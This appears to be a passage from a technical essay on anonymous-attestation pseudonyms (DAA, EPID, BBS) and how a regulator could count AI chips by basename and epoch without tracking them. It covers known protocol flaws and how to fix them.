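The decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption also rules out linking a chip's two pseudonyms by comparing them, without finding f. The assumption is that someone who sees g, gᵃ and gᵇ, for random a and b, cannot feasibly tell gᵃᵇ from a random element of the group. Let g be H(A). Then H(B) is gᵃ for some a that nobody knows. (In the small group, a is 8, because 4⁸ = 9.) The chip's pseudonym is gᶠ under A and gᵃᶠ under B, while another chip's pseudonym under B is an unrelated power of g. Anyone who could tell which pseudonym under B belongs to the first chip could also break the assumption.

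The assumption does not hold in every group. Many newer credentials rely on a pairing, a function e that combines two group elements so that e(gᵃ, hᵇ) equals e(g, h)ᵃᵇ. If the pairing accepted two elements from the pseudonyms' own group, anybody could check whether pseudonyms J_A and J_B from the two counts were made with the same secret by testing whether e(H(A), J_B) equals e(H(B), J_A). Designers avoid this by using pairings that take their inputs from two different groups, with no efficient way to map an element from one to the other.

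### Defining linkability

The formula for J has barely changed since 2004, but cryptographers took more than a decade to define what it should guarantee. In the 2004 scheme, the pseudonym served to expose TPMs whose secrets had leaked. Camenisch explains that a verifier could look for pseudonyms that matched a known leaked secret or appeared too often. A regulator counting chips looks for the same repeats but leaves them out of the total.

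The 2004 scheme's security proof compared it with an ideal trusted party that does the same job. *Anonymous attestation with user-controlled linkability* (Bernhard, Fuchsbauer and colleagues, 2013) showed that this comparison left out linking. The ideal party disclosed pseudonyms only to the attacker, and honest verifiers had no way to ask it whether two attestations were linked. The proof therefore put no condition on the linking test, and the scheme would still count as secure with a test that linked every pair of attestations or one that linked none. Given 1,000 answers from an operator's 600 chips, a regulator would count one chip with the first test and 1,000 with the second.

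Bernhard and colleagues also found an attack on linking in the 2004 scheme. They call the repair trivial and concede that whether this is an attack depends on what one expects DAA to achieve. Their own definition makes linking an explicit part of the scheme. Anyone can link signatures that a signer makes under the same basename, but the signer can omit the basename, and then nobody can link the signature to any other. *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (2018) states that, in variants with basenames, two messages from the same signer are unlinkable if and only if their basenames differ.

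This definition still treated a TPM and its host computer as one party, so either both were honest or both were dishonest. That assumption doesn't suit a cheating operator, who controls the host but may be unable to compromise the chip. Cryptographers dealt with this case in 2016, using a framework called universal composability. They defined an ideal party that records who signed what and uses that record to answer all requests to verify or link signatures. A real scheme is secure if no observer can distinguish it from the ideal party, whatever the attacker does and whatever other protocols are running at the same time.

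*One TPM to Bind Them All* (Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, 2017) adapted this definition for a new scheme. The definition guarantees that an attacker who controls n enrolled devices can produce at most n unlinkable signatures under one basename, which is almost exactly what a regulator needs. As long as the issuer is honest, an operator with 600 chips can't produce more than 600 pseudonyms under one basename, even if it has extracted the secret from every chip. The definition also protects honest chips. No one else can produce a signature that links to an honest chip's signature, and no one can tell whether signatures under two basenames came from one honest chip or two. Both protections hold even if the issuer is dishonest.

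Gaps in earlier proofs had practical consequences. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted a DAA scheme in which anyone could forge a credential by setting all four of its numbers to 1. Every power of 1 and every product of 1s is 1, so this credential passes the checks with any secret. Someone with a laptop could have made up a thousand secrets and passed the laptop off as a thousand chips. In the version by Camenisch and colleagues, the verifier rejects any credential whose first number is 1.

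### A flaw in the TPM 2.0 interface

A scheme that is sound on paper can also have a weakness in the commands a chip accepts. In TPM 2.0, the TPM computes only a short Schnorr proof with its secret, and the host builds the rest of the signature around it. A GPU might well split the signing in the same way, with its security processor acting as the TPM and the server's main processor as the host. In a count, the host belongs to the operator, who may be trying to cheat.

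The problem was that the host could learn gᶠ for any group element g it chose. It sent g to the TPM, which picked a random r and returned E = gʳ. Then, for a challenge c, the TPM returned s = r + c·f. The host could compute gˢ/E, which is gᶜᶠ, and take the c-th root to get gᶠ. (Roots are easy to compute in a group whose number of elements is known.) In the small group with f = 3, suppose the host sends 6, the TPM picks r = 5 and the challenge is 4. The TPM returns E = 6⁵ = 2 and s = 6. The host divides 6⁶ = 12 by 2 to get 6, and takes the fourth root to get 9, which is 6³.

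So the TPM would raise any element to the power of its secret f on request, a weakness known as a static Diffie–Hellman oracle. By feeding each answer back in, the host could obtain g raised to f, f², f³ and so on, and a long sequence of this kind makes f easier to find. Camenisch and colleagues estimate that this reduces security on the 256-bit curves TPMs use from 128 bits to 85, which cuts the attacker's work by a factor of about nine trillion. The remaining 2⁸⁵ steps are still a great deal of computation, but an operator who recovered f could sell the chip and keep answering as if they still had it. The oracle also endangered privacy, because someone who broke into a host could test whether its TPM had made an old signature, even an anonymous one.

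In the repaired interface, the host sends a text and the TPM hashes it to get g, so the host can no longer feed back an element of its choice. TPM 2.0 already did this for the basename, and its predecessor had a similar weakness there. Camenisch and colleagues made this repair by slightly modifying the existing commands, without adding new ones.

They also had to make it possible to prove that a host can't forge the TPM's signatures, because the published proof contained an error. Other researchers had suggested that the TPM mix its own random number into each signature. That makes a proof possible, but a sabotaged TPM could use the number to leak its serial number. Camenisch and colleagues have the TPM and the host choose the number together. The TPM commits to its part first, the host then picks its own, and the signature combines both. The host also contributes part of the secret f. It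 can't change its part later to get a new pseudonym, because the issuer certifies the sum.

This could matter a great deal if one state inspects another's data centres, and those data centres use chips made in the inspecting state. The inspected state would have reason to suspect that the chips secretly report their identities. With a joint random number and a shared secret, it only has to trust its own host computers to stop the chips from revealing their identities through the signatures. The Trusted Computing Group, which publishes the TPM standard, had adopted some of the changes when the paper appeared and was reviewing the others.

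Whitefield, Chen and colleagues later used the automated proof tool Tamarin to analyse the standardised elliptic-curve version of DAA. They confirmed that it is secure if no TPM is compromised, but if an attacker compromises even one, the expected authentication and secrecy properties fail for all of them. An operator with thousands of chips in its own building has plenty of opportunity to open one. The team proposed a minimal fix and verified it with Tamarin, so a design for AI chips should start from the corrected version.

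### How the schemes compare

Several families of schemes use this kind of pseudonym, under different names and with different credentials around it.

| Scheme | What fixes the scope | Signing without a pseudonym that links | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAA, 2004 | The verifier's name | Yes, with a random base | Credential modulo a large number n |
| Elliptic-curve DAA | A basename | Yes, with no basename | Less work for the chip |
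| EPID | A named base | Yes, with a random base | Exclusion of a device by one of its signatures |
| Domain-specific pseudonymous signatures | A domain, such as one public service | No | Design for identity documents |
| BBS pseudonyms | A context identifier | Yes, with an ordinary BBS proof | Disclosure of chosen facts, such as the chip model |

Most of these schemes let the signer produce signatures that cannot be linked. *Direct Anonymous Attestation with Optimal TPM Signing Efficiency* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) explains that DAA has a fully anonymous mode and a pseudonymous one. A regulator that wants a count must refuse anonymous signatures and any signature under a basename other than its own. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that works on replacing passwords, forbids basenames in its version of DAA to protect privacy, so hardware that follows its rules cannot support a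 count.

The move to elliptic curves mainly reduced computation. Brickell and Li (2010), in *A Pairing-Based DAA Scheme Further Reducing TPM Resources*, reported that their scheme was about five times as efficient for the TPM as an earlier one by Chen. In the scheme by Bernhard and colleagues, the TPM computes three powers per signature and the host computes four. Bernhard and colleagues observe that all earlier pairing-based DAA schemes used the same pseudonym formula as theirs, so the formula hardly affects the choice between schemes.

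EPID attaches a pair of values, B and Bᶠ, to every signature, where f is the device's secret. B is normally random, but with a named base it is the hash of an agreed text, and Bᶠ becomes the pseudonym J. A verifier can also exclude a device without learning its secret or identity, by putting the pair from an offending signature on a list. Every device must then prove that its own secret did not produce that pair. A regulator could use this to keep a chip caught cheating in one quarter out of the next quarter's count. But every chip would have to supply a separate proof for each entry, so the list has to stay short.

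The draft by Kalos and Bernstein has its own formula for combining several secrets f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, the option that gives some protection against quantum computers. The basename gives both a group element H(bsn) and an ordinary number z, and the pseudonym is

J = H(bsn)^(f₀ + f₁·z + f₂·z² + …).

With only one secret, this is the usual formula. The underlying BBS signatures have attracted wide industry interest, and both the World Wide Web Consortium and the Decentralized Identity Foundation include them in standardisation work. *Tight Security for BBS Signatures* (2026) reports that the draft standard for BBS has moved from an older variant, BBS+, to a simpler one that uses one fewer random number. Until recently the older variant had the better security proof, but the paper gives a tight proof for the most common uses of the simpler variant, including the standardised one. A tight proof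 shows that forging a signature is about as hard as solving the underlying mathematical problem, so designers do not need larger groups to compensate for a weaker guarantee. For a new design, BBS pseudonyms look the most attractive of these schemes because a chip can also disclose its model, though the pseudonym draft is unfinished and lacks a full security analysis, and DAA has a longer record in real hardware.

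### How long the computation takes

The most useful measurements come from *Scrappy* (2023), a system that limits how often a device can use a website. It runs DAA on real hardware with a basename for each site and period, and the website looks for repeated pseudonyms, much as a regulator would. *SpexPay* (2026), a payment system for shared radio spectrum, uses BBS+ to prove facts about a hidden device identifier. *bpK#* (2026) describes pseudonyms for national identity systems. The last column of the table shows each verification time multiplied by 100,000, to estimate the time needed to check 100,000 chips one after another.

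| System | Signing | Verification | 100,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrappy, TPM | 243 ms | 84 ms | 2 h 20 min |
| Scrappy, security token | 2,771 ms | 84 ms | 2 h 20 min |
| Scrappy, smartphone | 26 ms | 84 ms | 2 h 20 min |
| SpexPay | 46 ms (189 ms on a Raspberry Pi) | 85 ms | 2 h 21 min |
| bpK# | 5 ms | 8 ms | 13 min |

These systems prove different things on different machines, so the table shows only the general scale. Scrappy's 84 milliseconds include about 10 for searching and updating a log of 100,000 earlier entries. The verification itself used one of the test server's 64 cores. If the work divided evenly among all of them, the server could check 100,000 chips in a little over two minutes. A signature takes 261 bytes, or 660 in Scrappy's encoding. At the larger size, signatures for the whole fleet take 66 megabytes. The log of 100,000 pseudonyms needs less than 7 megabytes.

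With 50 leaked secrets on a revocation list, Scrappy's verification time rose to 151 milliseconds, which would bring the single-core total to more than four hours. A regulator can avoid most of the added time because all the chips in its count use the same basename. It can compute the 50 forbidden pseudonyms once, before the count begins, and then check each J against them.

Stronger cryptography would increase the times somewhat. Scrappy uses a 256-bit curve only because its TPM supports no other pairing curve, and notes that a 638-bit curve would be safer. SpexPay and bpK# already use the newer, stronger curve BLS12-381.

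The operator's chips can all sign at the same time. No one appears to have published signing times for a GPU's security processor, which may be much slower than the GPU itself. The security token in the Scrappy tests is a reasonable guide to how slow one might be, since it has a simple 80 MHz processor and no special hardware for DAA. Even at that speed, each chip would spend less than three seconds on a count. For comparison, a hardware TPM in *Proof of Cloud* (2025) took about 0.55 seconds to perform an ordinary attestation, reading eight of its measurement registers and signing them with a normal, identifying key.

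## Who sets the basename, and pseudonyms for each verifier

Whoever chooses the basename decides which answers a verifier can link, and both sides of an inspection could abuse that choice. An operator could inflate the count by using a new basename for every answer, and a regulator could track chips by using one basename for all agencies and years.

### An operator that varies the basename

Intel's *Signing and Verification Tutorial* describes a sample EPID program in which the person running it supplies the basename. If they leave it out, the program uses a random one. In a data centre, that person would work for the operator.

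If the regulator accepts any basename that arrives with an answer, an operator can make 600 chips look like 1,000. It has all 600 sign under "national compliance count, first quarter of 2027", then has 400 of them sign again under the same text with a full stop at the end. The two texts hash to unrelated group elements, so the regulator receives 1,000 different pseudonyms, each with a valid proof.

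The regulator therefore has to choose one text, exact to the last character, for the whole count and hash its own copy when it checks a proof. In *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms*, Camenisch requires the same of any party that looks for repeats.

Intel's *In-Depth Explanation of Basenames* gives the example of a voting machine that uses one basename for each office up for election. Someone who votes twice for the same office produces the same pseudonym twice, but nobody can connect that person's votes for different offices. Likewise, a count of chips uses one basename, so each chip is counted only once.

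Some schemes allow several pseudonyms per scope. *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials* (Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat, 2025) describes pseudonyms for the EU's digital identity wallet and adds an index to the scope, so that a person can keep separate family and business accounts with one retailer. The retailer can cap the index, and the wallet proves in zero knowledge that its index is within the cap. With a cap of two, the operator's 600 chips could be counted as 1,200. A count of chips therefore has to fix the index at a single value.

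### Contexts chosen by the prover or fixed by the verifier

Kalos and Bernstein call the basename a context identifier, and their draft describes different uses depending on who chooses it. For a "certifiable" pseudonym, the prover chooses the context and sends it with the pseudonym. The pair forms an identity that nobody else can claim, and the prover can take on a new one by changing the context. An anonymous author could use this to show that two articles came from the same person. For a "scope exclusive" pseudonym, the verifier chooses the context and can recognise a returning prover.

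Only the second kind suits counting, since the first would let an operator create as many identities as it liked. But the same procedure verifies both kinds, and it takes the context as an input without checking who chose it. The regulator's software therefore has to supply the context itself, because if it used the context that arrived with each proof, all 1,000 of the operator's answers would pass.

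### A regulator that picks any basename

Letting the regulator fix the basename protects the count, but it also allows the regulator to copy another agency's basename. Suppose a trade ministry runs its own count under "export control count, first quarter of 2027" and keeps import licences on file next to the pseudonyms. If the regulator asks the same chips to sign under the ministry's basename, it receives the pseudonyms the ministry already has, and the two agencies can match their records chip by chip. The regulator can do this without spoiling its own count. It sends each chip two requests over one connection, one under each basename, and learns which entry in its list corresponds to which entry in the ministry's.

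Smyth and colleagues distinguish three degrees of linkage. A verifier may be able to link a device's dealings with one of its services, or with several of its services that share a basename. If several verifiers share a basename, they can link the device's dealings with all of them. A single regulator needs only the first degree for its count.

The regulator could also keep one basename forever and track the chips almost as well as it could with their device keys. Camenisch mentions using a new basename for each verifier and day as one way to limit this tracking.

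Intel advises telling users when a basename is in use and giving them control over it. In a count, the operator can safely be allowed to refuse a basename, because the regulator will see that answers are missing. But if the operator could substitute its own basename, it could inflate the count without the regulator noticing.

### A separate pseudonym for each verifier

The usual protection is to include the verifier's identity in the basename and have the chip or its host refuse any basename that names a different verifier. Camenisch argues that if every party that checks for repeats derives its base from its own name, each party can link only the dealings a device has had with that party. This holds even if the issuer and all the verifiers pool their records, as long as the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption is true.

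Somebody still has to check the name, because the regulator could write the ministry's name in its request. Mayrhofer and colleagues therefore require that no service can request another service's scope. They suggest taking the name from the service's TLS certificate, which a web server uses to prove its identity at the start of an encrypted connection. The wallet then uses the name of the party it is connected to. In a data centre, the host could do this for its chips. Smyth and colleagues also want the host to authenticate the verifier, and point out that the DAA protocol does not require it.

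The draft by Kalos and Bernstein includes a variant designed to undo this separation. In their hypothetical example, a company uses a different pseudonym with each vendor when it buys hazardous chemicals, so the vendors cannot combine their records of its purchases. The vendors report every purchase to a monitor. The company reveals its pseudonym secret only to the monitor, which can then add up the purchases. A monitor that held the pseudonym secrets of AI chips could compute every pseudonym the chips ever use, under any basename. This might suit an agency looking for smuggled chips, but for a simple count it is no more private than a register of device keys.

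### Building a basename field by field

A basename for the running example might consist of three fields: "national AI regulator, with its public key", "compliance count" and "first quarter of 2027".

| Field | What it permits | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | The regulator links answers sent to it | The regulator and the ministry match their lists |
| Purpose | The regulator links answers within the compliance count | The regulator matches the count with its other records, such as incident reports |
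| Epoch | The regulator spots repeats during the quarter | The regulator follows a chip into the next quarter |

The middle and right-hand columns hold only if the chips answer under the right basename each time and send nothing else that identifies them.

Smyth and colleagues recommend a similar structure, with fields for the public keys of the issuer and the verifier, the service's web address, its terms and conditions, start and expiry dates, and the type of message that the device signs. They reason that a device cannot remember every basename it has used, but it can judge whether a structured basename fits the service. An earlier list by the same team also allows a user name, a password and, only for basenames that should prevent linking, a random string.

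Such extra fields are dangerous in a count, where every field must have the same value for every chip. If the regulator accepts m different basenames in one count, each chip can have m pseudonyms, and n chips can pass for up to n × m chips.

If the basename includes a field for the site, an operator can get the same chip counted twice. Suppose an operator claims 600 chips at a northern site and 400 at a southern one, but owns only 600, all in the north. All 600 answer under the northern basename. The operator then relays the southern challenges to 400 of the same chips, which answer again under the southern basename. The regulator receives 1,000 different pseudonyms from 600 chips. A field for the operator's name causes the same problem when two companies lend each other chips, because a borrowed chip can answer once for each company.

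If the regulator wants to know the site, it can have each chip include the site in the signed message, next to the nonce. Each of the 400 chips would then show up with one pseudonym and two sites. This reduces privacy, since the regulator can see which chips move between sites during the quarter. The site would also still be the operator's claim, because the chip cannot determine its own location.

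An issuer may run several groups of devices, each with its own public key. In the 2004 DAA scheme, a device can have the same secret in two groups. If those groups also share certain parameters, the device has the same pseudonym in both under a given basename. Smyth and colleagues propose preventing this link by hashing the group's public key together with the basename. They note that the original scheme gives stronger accountability and the altered one stronger privacy. The original is safer for a count, because if a manufacturer changed its public key halfway through a quarter and enrolled its chips again, the altered scheme would give every chip a second pseudonym.

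Camenisch goes further in separating purposes, by splitting the check for repeats from whatever the device does next. For AI chips, the two stages could work like this:

1. The chip shows its pseudonym to a counting office, which checks that it has not appeared before in this count and grants a one-time certificate. The certificate contains the name of a second office and a random number, both hidden from the counting office.
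2. Later, the chip presents the certificate to the second office along with an anonymous attestation and, for example, a report on its workload. A zero-knowledge proof shows that both belong to the same chip.

The second office would get at most one report per chip but no pseudonyms, so it could not combine a chip's reports into a profile. Even if both offices belonged to the regulator, the regulator could not match the reports with the pseudonyms, as long as enough time passed between the two stages. A regulator that only wants a count does not need the extra stage, but it might help one that also wants to collect sensitive details from the same chips.

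### When the issuer and the verifier share a basename

Naming the verifier in the basename does not keep a chip anonymous to an organisation that also enrolled it. Smyth and colleagues found this flaw in the 2004 scheme, where a chip gives the same pseudonym to an issuer and a verifier that use the same basename.

In the small group, suppose the basename "national AI agency" hashes to 4. The chip with the secret 3 enrols, and the agency records N = 4³ = 18 next to the chip's device key. When the agency later counts chips under the same basename, it receives 18 again and can look up the device key without solving any hard mathematical problem.

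A dishonest issuer and verifier need only agree on a basename and find a device willing to use it with both. An eavesdropper who controls neither of them can also carry out the attack, as Smyth and colleagues later showed, under three conditions:

- The eavesdropper can see which device is enrolling.
- The issuer and the verifier happen to share a basename.
- The device is willing to use that basename with both.

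These conditions are realistic. The protocol does not specify how a device sends its public key to the issuer, and the team thinks it is reasonable to assume that the key is sent unencrypted. The protocol also does not forbid a shared basename, which is a natural choice for a company that registers customers and then serves them. The designers of idemix, the credential system on which DAA is based, had presented such a case. The device lacks the resources to detect that it has used the basename before.

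The repair puts a 0 in front of the basename at enrolment and a 1 at attestation. The two texts might then hash to 4 and 9, so the chip would send 18 when it enrols and 16 when it is counted. ProVerif, an automated tool for analysing protocols, found an attack on the original version in 39 seconds and confirmed in 26 seconds that the repaired one preserves privacy. Only the host's software has to change, which was fortunate because by one estimate more than 500 million computers contained a TPM of the affected generation.

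A dishonest host gains nothing by using the wrong digit in a count, because the regulator computes the group element with a 1 and rejects anything else. But the repair separates only enrolment from attestation. Two verifiers that use the same basename both put a 1 in front of it, so they can still match their lists of pseudonyms.

### Who could enforce the rules

The regulator can enforce the basename on its own against a dishonest operator, because a pseudonym made under any other basename fails verification, whatever the host or even a compromised chip does. Protecting the operator from a dishonest regulator requires a check on the operator's side, which can be put in several places.

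Smyth and colleagues have the host check each basename it receives. The host compares the basename with the details of the application, looks it up in a blacklist of basenames it no longer accepts, and can ask the verifier to authenticate itself. The operator controls the host and wants to protect its own records, so it has good reason to refuse a regulator that sends the ministry's basename. The host must receive the basename as readable text, because if the regulator could send a bare group element, the host might not recognise it as the ministry's. An intruder who takes over the host can bypass the check, but DAA does not guarantee privacy in that case, since a corrupt host can reveal its identity anyway.

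**The chip's firmware.** A rule in the firmware would still apply if an intruder controlled the host. The chip could refuse any text without the agreed fields, or any request that the named verifier had not signed. A dishonest operator would have to break into the chip to change the rule. But the manufacturer writes the firmware, and a government with power over the manufacturer could order an update that removes the rule. An inspected state might therefore prefer to rely on its own hosts.

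Regulators could publish their basenames in a public list before each count. Operators could then see if two regulators planned to use the same basename, or if one had failed to change its own, and no operator could claim to have misunderstood the text. Smyth and colleagues reject the idea of a worldwide body that hands out unique basenames for DAA, because it would create a bottleneck, cost too much to set up and probably charge fees. A list for AI chips would be far smaller. Ten regulators that each ran two counts a quarter would add only 80 entries a year. Each basename would contain its verifier's public key, so they wouldn't need a central body to keep the entries distinct. But a list doesn't stop a regulator from sending a basename that belongs to someone else, so the host or the chip still has to check who is asking.

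The regulator could sign each request, including the basename and the nonce, and the host or chip could check the signature with the public key in the basename. The regulator could then no longer make up requests under the ministry's basename, because it lacks the ministry's private key. It could still pass on a genuine request from the ministry and read the answer on its way back, unless the host encrypted the answer to the ministry's key. Signed requests also give the operator evidence for a court if a regulator makes an improper request. They don't prevent a dishonest operator from answering under a different basename, but the regulator's own check does.

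A sensible arrangement would combine signed requests with a public list and have the host check both. If the operator trusts the manufacturer, the firmware could serve as a second barrier. This would stop one agency from secretly copying another's basename. It would not stop two agencies from colluding, since the ministry could sign requests on the regulator's behalf and hand over the answers. A regulator with the legal power to demand answers might also compel operators to accept a basename they would rather refuse, although it would have to do so openly because the list is public.

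## Making pseudonyms expire after each epoch

On 1 April 2027, the regulator in the running example changes the last field of its basename from "first quarter of 2027" to "second quarter of 2027". This gives every chip a new pseudonym, but each chip keeps its secret and credential. The issuer plays no part in the change. The regulator doesn't have to delete its old list, because it cannot feasibly match the entries with the answers that arrive from April onwards.

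### How long an epoch should last

In *A Direct Anonymous Attestation Scheme for Embedded Devices* (2007), Ge and Tate described this interval as adjustable by the verifier. Their version of DAA, meant for phones and other small devices, replaces the basename with a "linkability class identifier". If this identifier is, for example, a server's name followed by the date, the server can link a device's signatures within one day but not from one day to the next. A very short interval comes close to full unlinkability, and one that never ends gives the device a permanent pseudonym.

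Ge and Tate wanted verifiers to notice devices that sign suspiciously often, and a longer interval gives them more signatures to compare. For counting chips, an epoch only has to cover one full round of answers.

The amount of tracking also depends on how often a chip reports. For a chip that reports every hour, the figures are:

| Epoch | Reports linked by one pseudonym | Pseudonyms per year |
|---|---|---|
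| One year | 8,760 | 1 |
| One quarter of 90 days | 2,160 | 4 |
| One day | 24 | 365 |
| One hour | 1 | 8,760 |

With a yearly epoch, the regulator gets a continuous record of each chip, including when it was idle and when its firmware changed. With an hourly epoch, it gets separate reports that it can't link from one hour to the next. The regulator can count distinct chips at every epoch length in the table.

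If a chip answers only once a quarter, the regulator has no other answers from that quarter to link to it, so a quarterly epoch reveals no more than a daily one. A regulator that wants both a quarterly count and hourly reports could therefore use a quarterly basename for the count and hourly basenames for the reports. The chips would have to send the two kinds of answer separately, because otherwise the regulator could link them.

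### What the regulator gives up

Adding the counts from different epochs does not necessarily give the number of distinct chips. Suppose the operator's fleet produces 600 pseudonyms in each quarterly epoch of 2027. The operator may have run the same 600 chips all year, 2,400 different ones, or any number in between. In general, the number of distinct chips over several epochs lies between the largest single count and the sum of the counts. A year-long epoch would give the number for the year, but it would also link each chip's reports across that year.

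For the same reason, the regulator has to count all operators in the same epoch. Two companies that own 600 chips each could each claim 1,000 by borrowing 400 from the other. If the regulator counts both companies in the first quarter, under one basename, it receives two lists of 1,000 pseudonyms with 800 in common, and finds 1,200 chips. If it counts one company in the first quarter and the other in the second, the lists have no pseudonyms in common, and it finds 2,000.

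Missed answers also lower the count more when epochs are short, because each epoch has time for fewer challenges. A chip that answers no challenges during an epoch is missing from that epoch's count, even if it answers in other epochs. Suppose each of the 600 chips misses 5% of its challenges at random. With one challenge per epoch, the expected count is 570 chips. With k challenges it is 600 × (1 − 0.05ᵏ), which is 598.5 for two challenges and 599.9 for three. If challenges are hourly, random failures therefore have almost no effect on a daily count but lower an hourly count by about 5%.

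Repairs are not random in this way. A chip that spends three weeks in a workshop misses 21 daily counts but still appears in the quarterly count, provided its secret is unchanged. Long epochs can overcount, since a retired chip and its replacement can both appear in one count. A regulator that wants to know how many chips an operator runs at one time should choose an epoch of a day or a few days, with several challenges in each epoch.

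### Errors at the boundary

Suppose the regulator runs a count overnight on 31 March. At two minutes to midnight, all 600 chips answer under the first quarter's basename. At two minutes past, 400 of them answer again under the second quarter's. If the regulator adds the two lists together, it has 1,000 different pseudonyms, all with valid proofs, and the operator's false claim passes. The regulator can prevent this by keeping one basename until the count is finished, even if the quarter ends first.

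Late answers need a similar rule. An answer made under the first quarter's basename belongs on the first quarter's list, even if a slow network delivers it on 1 April. The regulator can accept such answers for, say, an hour and then close the list. Both basenames are in use during that hour, but this doesn't affect either count as long as the regulator keeps the two lists separate.

If each chip works out the epoch for itself, a chip whose clock is five minutes slow would use the old basename just after midnight, and the regulator would reject a legitimate answer. Accepting either basename for the same count would allow the double answers described above. Putting the basename in the request is simpler, because the chip then needs no clock to answer correctly.

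### Who has to supply the time

*How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) sets out two requirements for naming periods. Everyone in a period must use the same name for it, and that name must never be reused for another period. Verifiers want to enforce the first requirement, because a user with two names for one period gets extra chances to answer. Users want to enforce both, because a verifier could recognise a user whose name for the period differs slightly from everyone else's, and could link a user's answers across two periods that share a name.

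The regulator can rely on its own clock when it counts chips, because it chooses the basename and can tell from the fresh nonce that the chip made the proof after receiving the request. The operator needs a clock to protect its privacy. Otherwise, the regulator could send each chip two requests in May, one under the current basename and one under the first quarter's, and match the pseudonyms on its lists for the two quarters. It could also ask for next year's pseudonyms in advance. The host computer can prevent this by comparing the dates in the basename with its own clock and refusing requests for any epoch that has ended or has not begun. The regulator does not have to trust the host's clock, since that clock protects only the operator.

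A chip without a clock could partly enforce expiry by storing the number of the latest epoch it has seen and refusing earlier ones. Camenisch and colleagues propose a similar check, in which a device checks that nobody has turned its clock back since it last answered. But a single request labelled "2040" would make the clockless chip refuse every honest request for years. If requests had to be signed by the regulator, only the regulator could carry out this attack. A time signed by a reliable source that neither side controls would prevent it.

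Camenisch and colleagues warn that the parties in a distributed system can agree on the time only within some margin, and that an attacker may manipulate the time servers. They advise against running the protocol when one period is ending and the next is beginning. A regulator that counts in the middle of a quarter can tolerate clocks that are wrong by days.

Camenisch and colleagues describe another method, a protocol by Damgård, Dupont and Pedersen that doesn't need clocks. Every user contributes random data to the name of the period, so each user knows the name is new without having to remember the old ones. For a fleet of chips, this would require an extra round of messages before each count, and a chip that missed the round couldn't be sure the name was new.

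The regulator would have to trust the chip's clock only if chips signed reports offline, without a nonce. In that case, an operator that could set the clock forward could have a chip sign a year of hourly reports in advance and then sell the chip. Even the security token in the Scrappy tests, which took 2.8 seconds per signature, could sign all 8,760 reports in under seven hours.

### Several unlinkable answers per epoch

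A chip's pseudonym for an epoch links everything the chip sends under that epoch's basename. Camenisch and colleagues designed a method that lets each user answer up to n times per period without any link between the answers. They had in mind car sensors that report road conditions, where a few false reports do little harm but a captured sensor must not be able to send thousands.

Each user obtains a "dispenser" from the issuer once, and it refills itself with n tokens at the start of every period. If the user were a chip, it would hold two secrets that the issuer has certified without seeing them. One is a seed s. The other is a private key, and the issuer keeps the matching public key P in its register. From the seed, the chip computes the function

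F(x) = g^(1/(s + x)),

where g is a fixed group element and 1/(s + x) is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by s + x, counting exponents in the usual repeating way. The results look random to anyone who does not know s. The input x combines a label (0 or 1), the epoch t and an index i, which runs from 0 to n − 1. To use a token:

1. The regulator sends the chip a random number R.
2. The chip takes its next unused index i and computes a serial number, S = F(0, t, i).
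3. It computes a second value, E = P · F(1, t, i)ᴿ.
4. It proves in zero knowledge that the issuer certified its secrets, that S and E follow these formulas, and that i lies between 0 and n − 1. The proof does not reveal i.
5. The regulator checks the proof and stores S, E and R.

The seed, the epoch and the index determine S, so a chip has exactly n serial numbers per epoch. If it answers n + 1 times, it must repeat a serial number.

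An earlier scheme by Damgård, Dupont and Pedersen limits anonymous answers in a different way, but it allows only one per period and requires much more computation. It takes 57 + 68k exponentiations per answer to limit a cheater's chance of success to 1 in 2ᵏ, or 1,417 for a chance of about one in a million. The scheme by Camenisch and colleagues takes 35, or 13 when n is 1.

### How a repeated token exposes its owner

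The value E hides the public key P behind a random-looking factor. A chip that uses the same token twice hides P behind the same factor raised to two different powers, and the regulator can remove it. Write F₁ for F(1, t, i), and let R and R′ be the regulator's two random numbers. The regulator then has

E = P · F₁ᴿ and E′ = P · F₁ᴿ′.

Dividing E by E′ cancels P and leaves F₁^(R − R′). The regulator takes the (R − R′)th root to get F₁, then computes P = E/F₁ᴿ.

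In the group of remainders modulo 23, let P be 8 and F₁ be 9. The regulator sends R = 2 the first time, and the chip returns E = 8·9² = 4. The second time, the regulator sends R′ = 5 and receives E′ = 8·9⁵ = 18. The regulator divides 18 by 4 to get 16, then takes the cube root, since 5 − 2 = 3, to get F₁ = 9. Dividing 4 by 9² then gives P = 8, and the issuer can look up which chip registered that key. The regulator must pick R at random each time, since two equal values would give the same equation twice.

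This might help detect copied secrets, which are hard to spot with ordinary pseudonyms. An honest chip never uses a token twice, so a repeated serial number suggests a copy, and E shows which chip the secrets came from. But an operator that controls all the copies can divide the n tokens among them so that none repeats. The method is more likely to catch copies held by people who don't coordinate.

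For a simple count, exposure is an unnecessary risk. A chip that answers twice does no damage because the regulator ignores the repeat, so E could be left out.

### Allowing for honest mistakes

A chip that restarts may lose track of its index and reuse a token. Camenisch and colleagues offer "glitch protection" to avoid exposing the chip for this, tolerating up to m repeats in a longer monitoring interval, such as a year. A chip with no repeats stays unlinkable. If a chip has between 1 and m repeats, the regulator can link the repeated tokens to one another but cannot identify the chip. More than m repeats reveal the chip's public key.

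The chip sends a third value, K, which hides a pseudonym for the monitoring interval the same way E hid the public key. A repeated token reveals that pseudonym. The new version of E hides the public key behind m factors that stay the same throughout the interval and one that is specific to the token. Each answer gives the regulator one equation, so a repeated token gives two. If m is 3 and the chip has repeated three different tokens, the regulator has six equations but seven unknowns: the public key, three interval factors and three token factors. A fourth repeated token makes it eight equations and eight unknowns, which the regulator can almost certainly solve.

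The monitoring interval also has a boundary problem, because a cheater could make m repeats in late December and another m in early January. Camenisch and colleagues therefore give a second version that counts repeats over any W consecutive periods. In this version, everyone must be able to work out the names for future periods, so the names cannot be made from users' random contributions.

### What the tokens reveal about the number of chips

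If the regulator receives d different serial numbers in an epoch, at least d/n chips (rounded up) must have answered, because each chip has only n of them. At most d chips can have answered. With n = 24, the operator's 600 chips can produce up to 14,400 serial numbers, enough to prove that it has at least 600 chips. To prove that it has 1,000, it would need more than 23,976 serial numbers.

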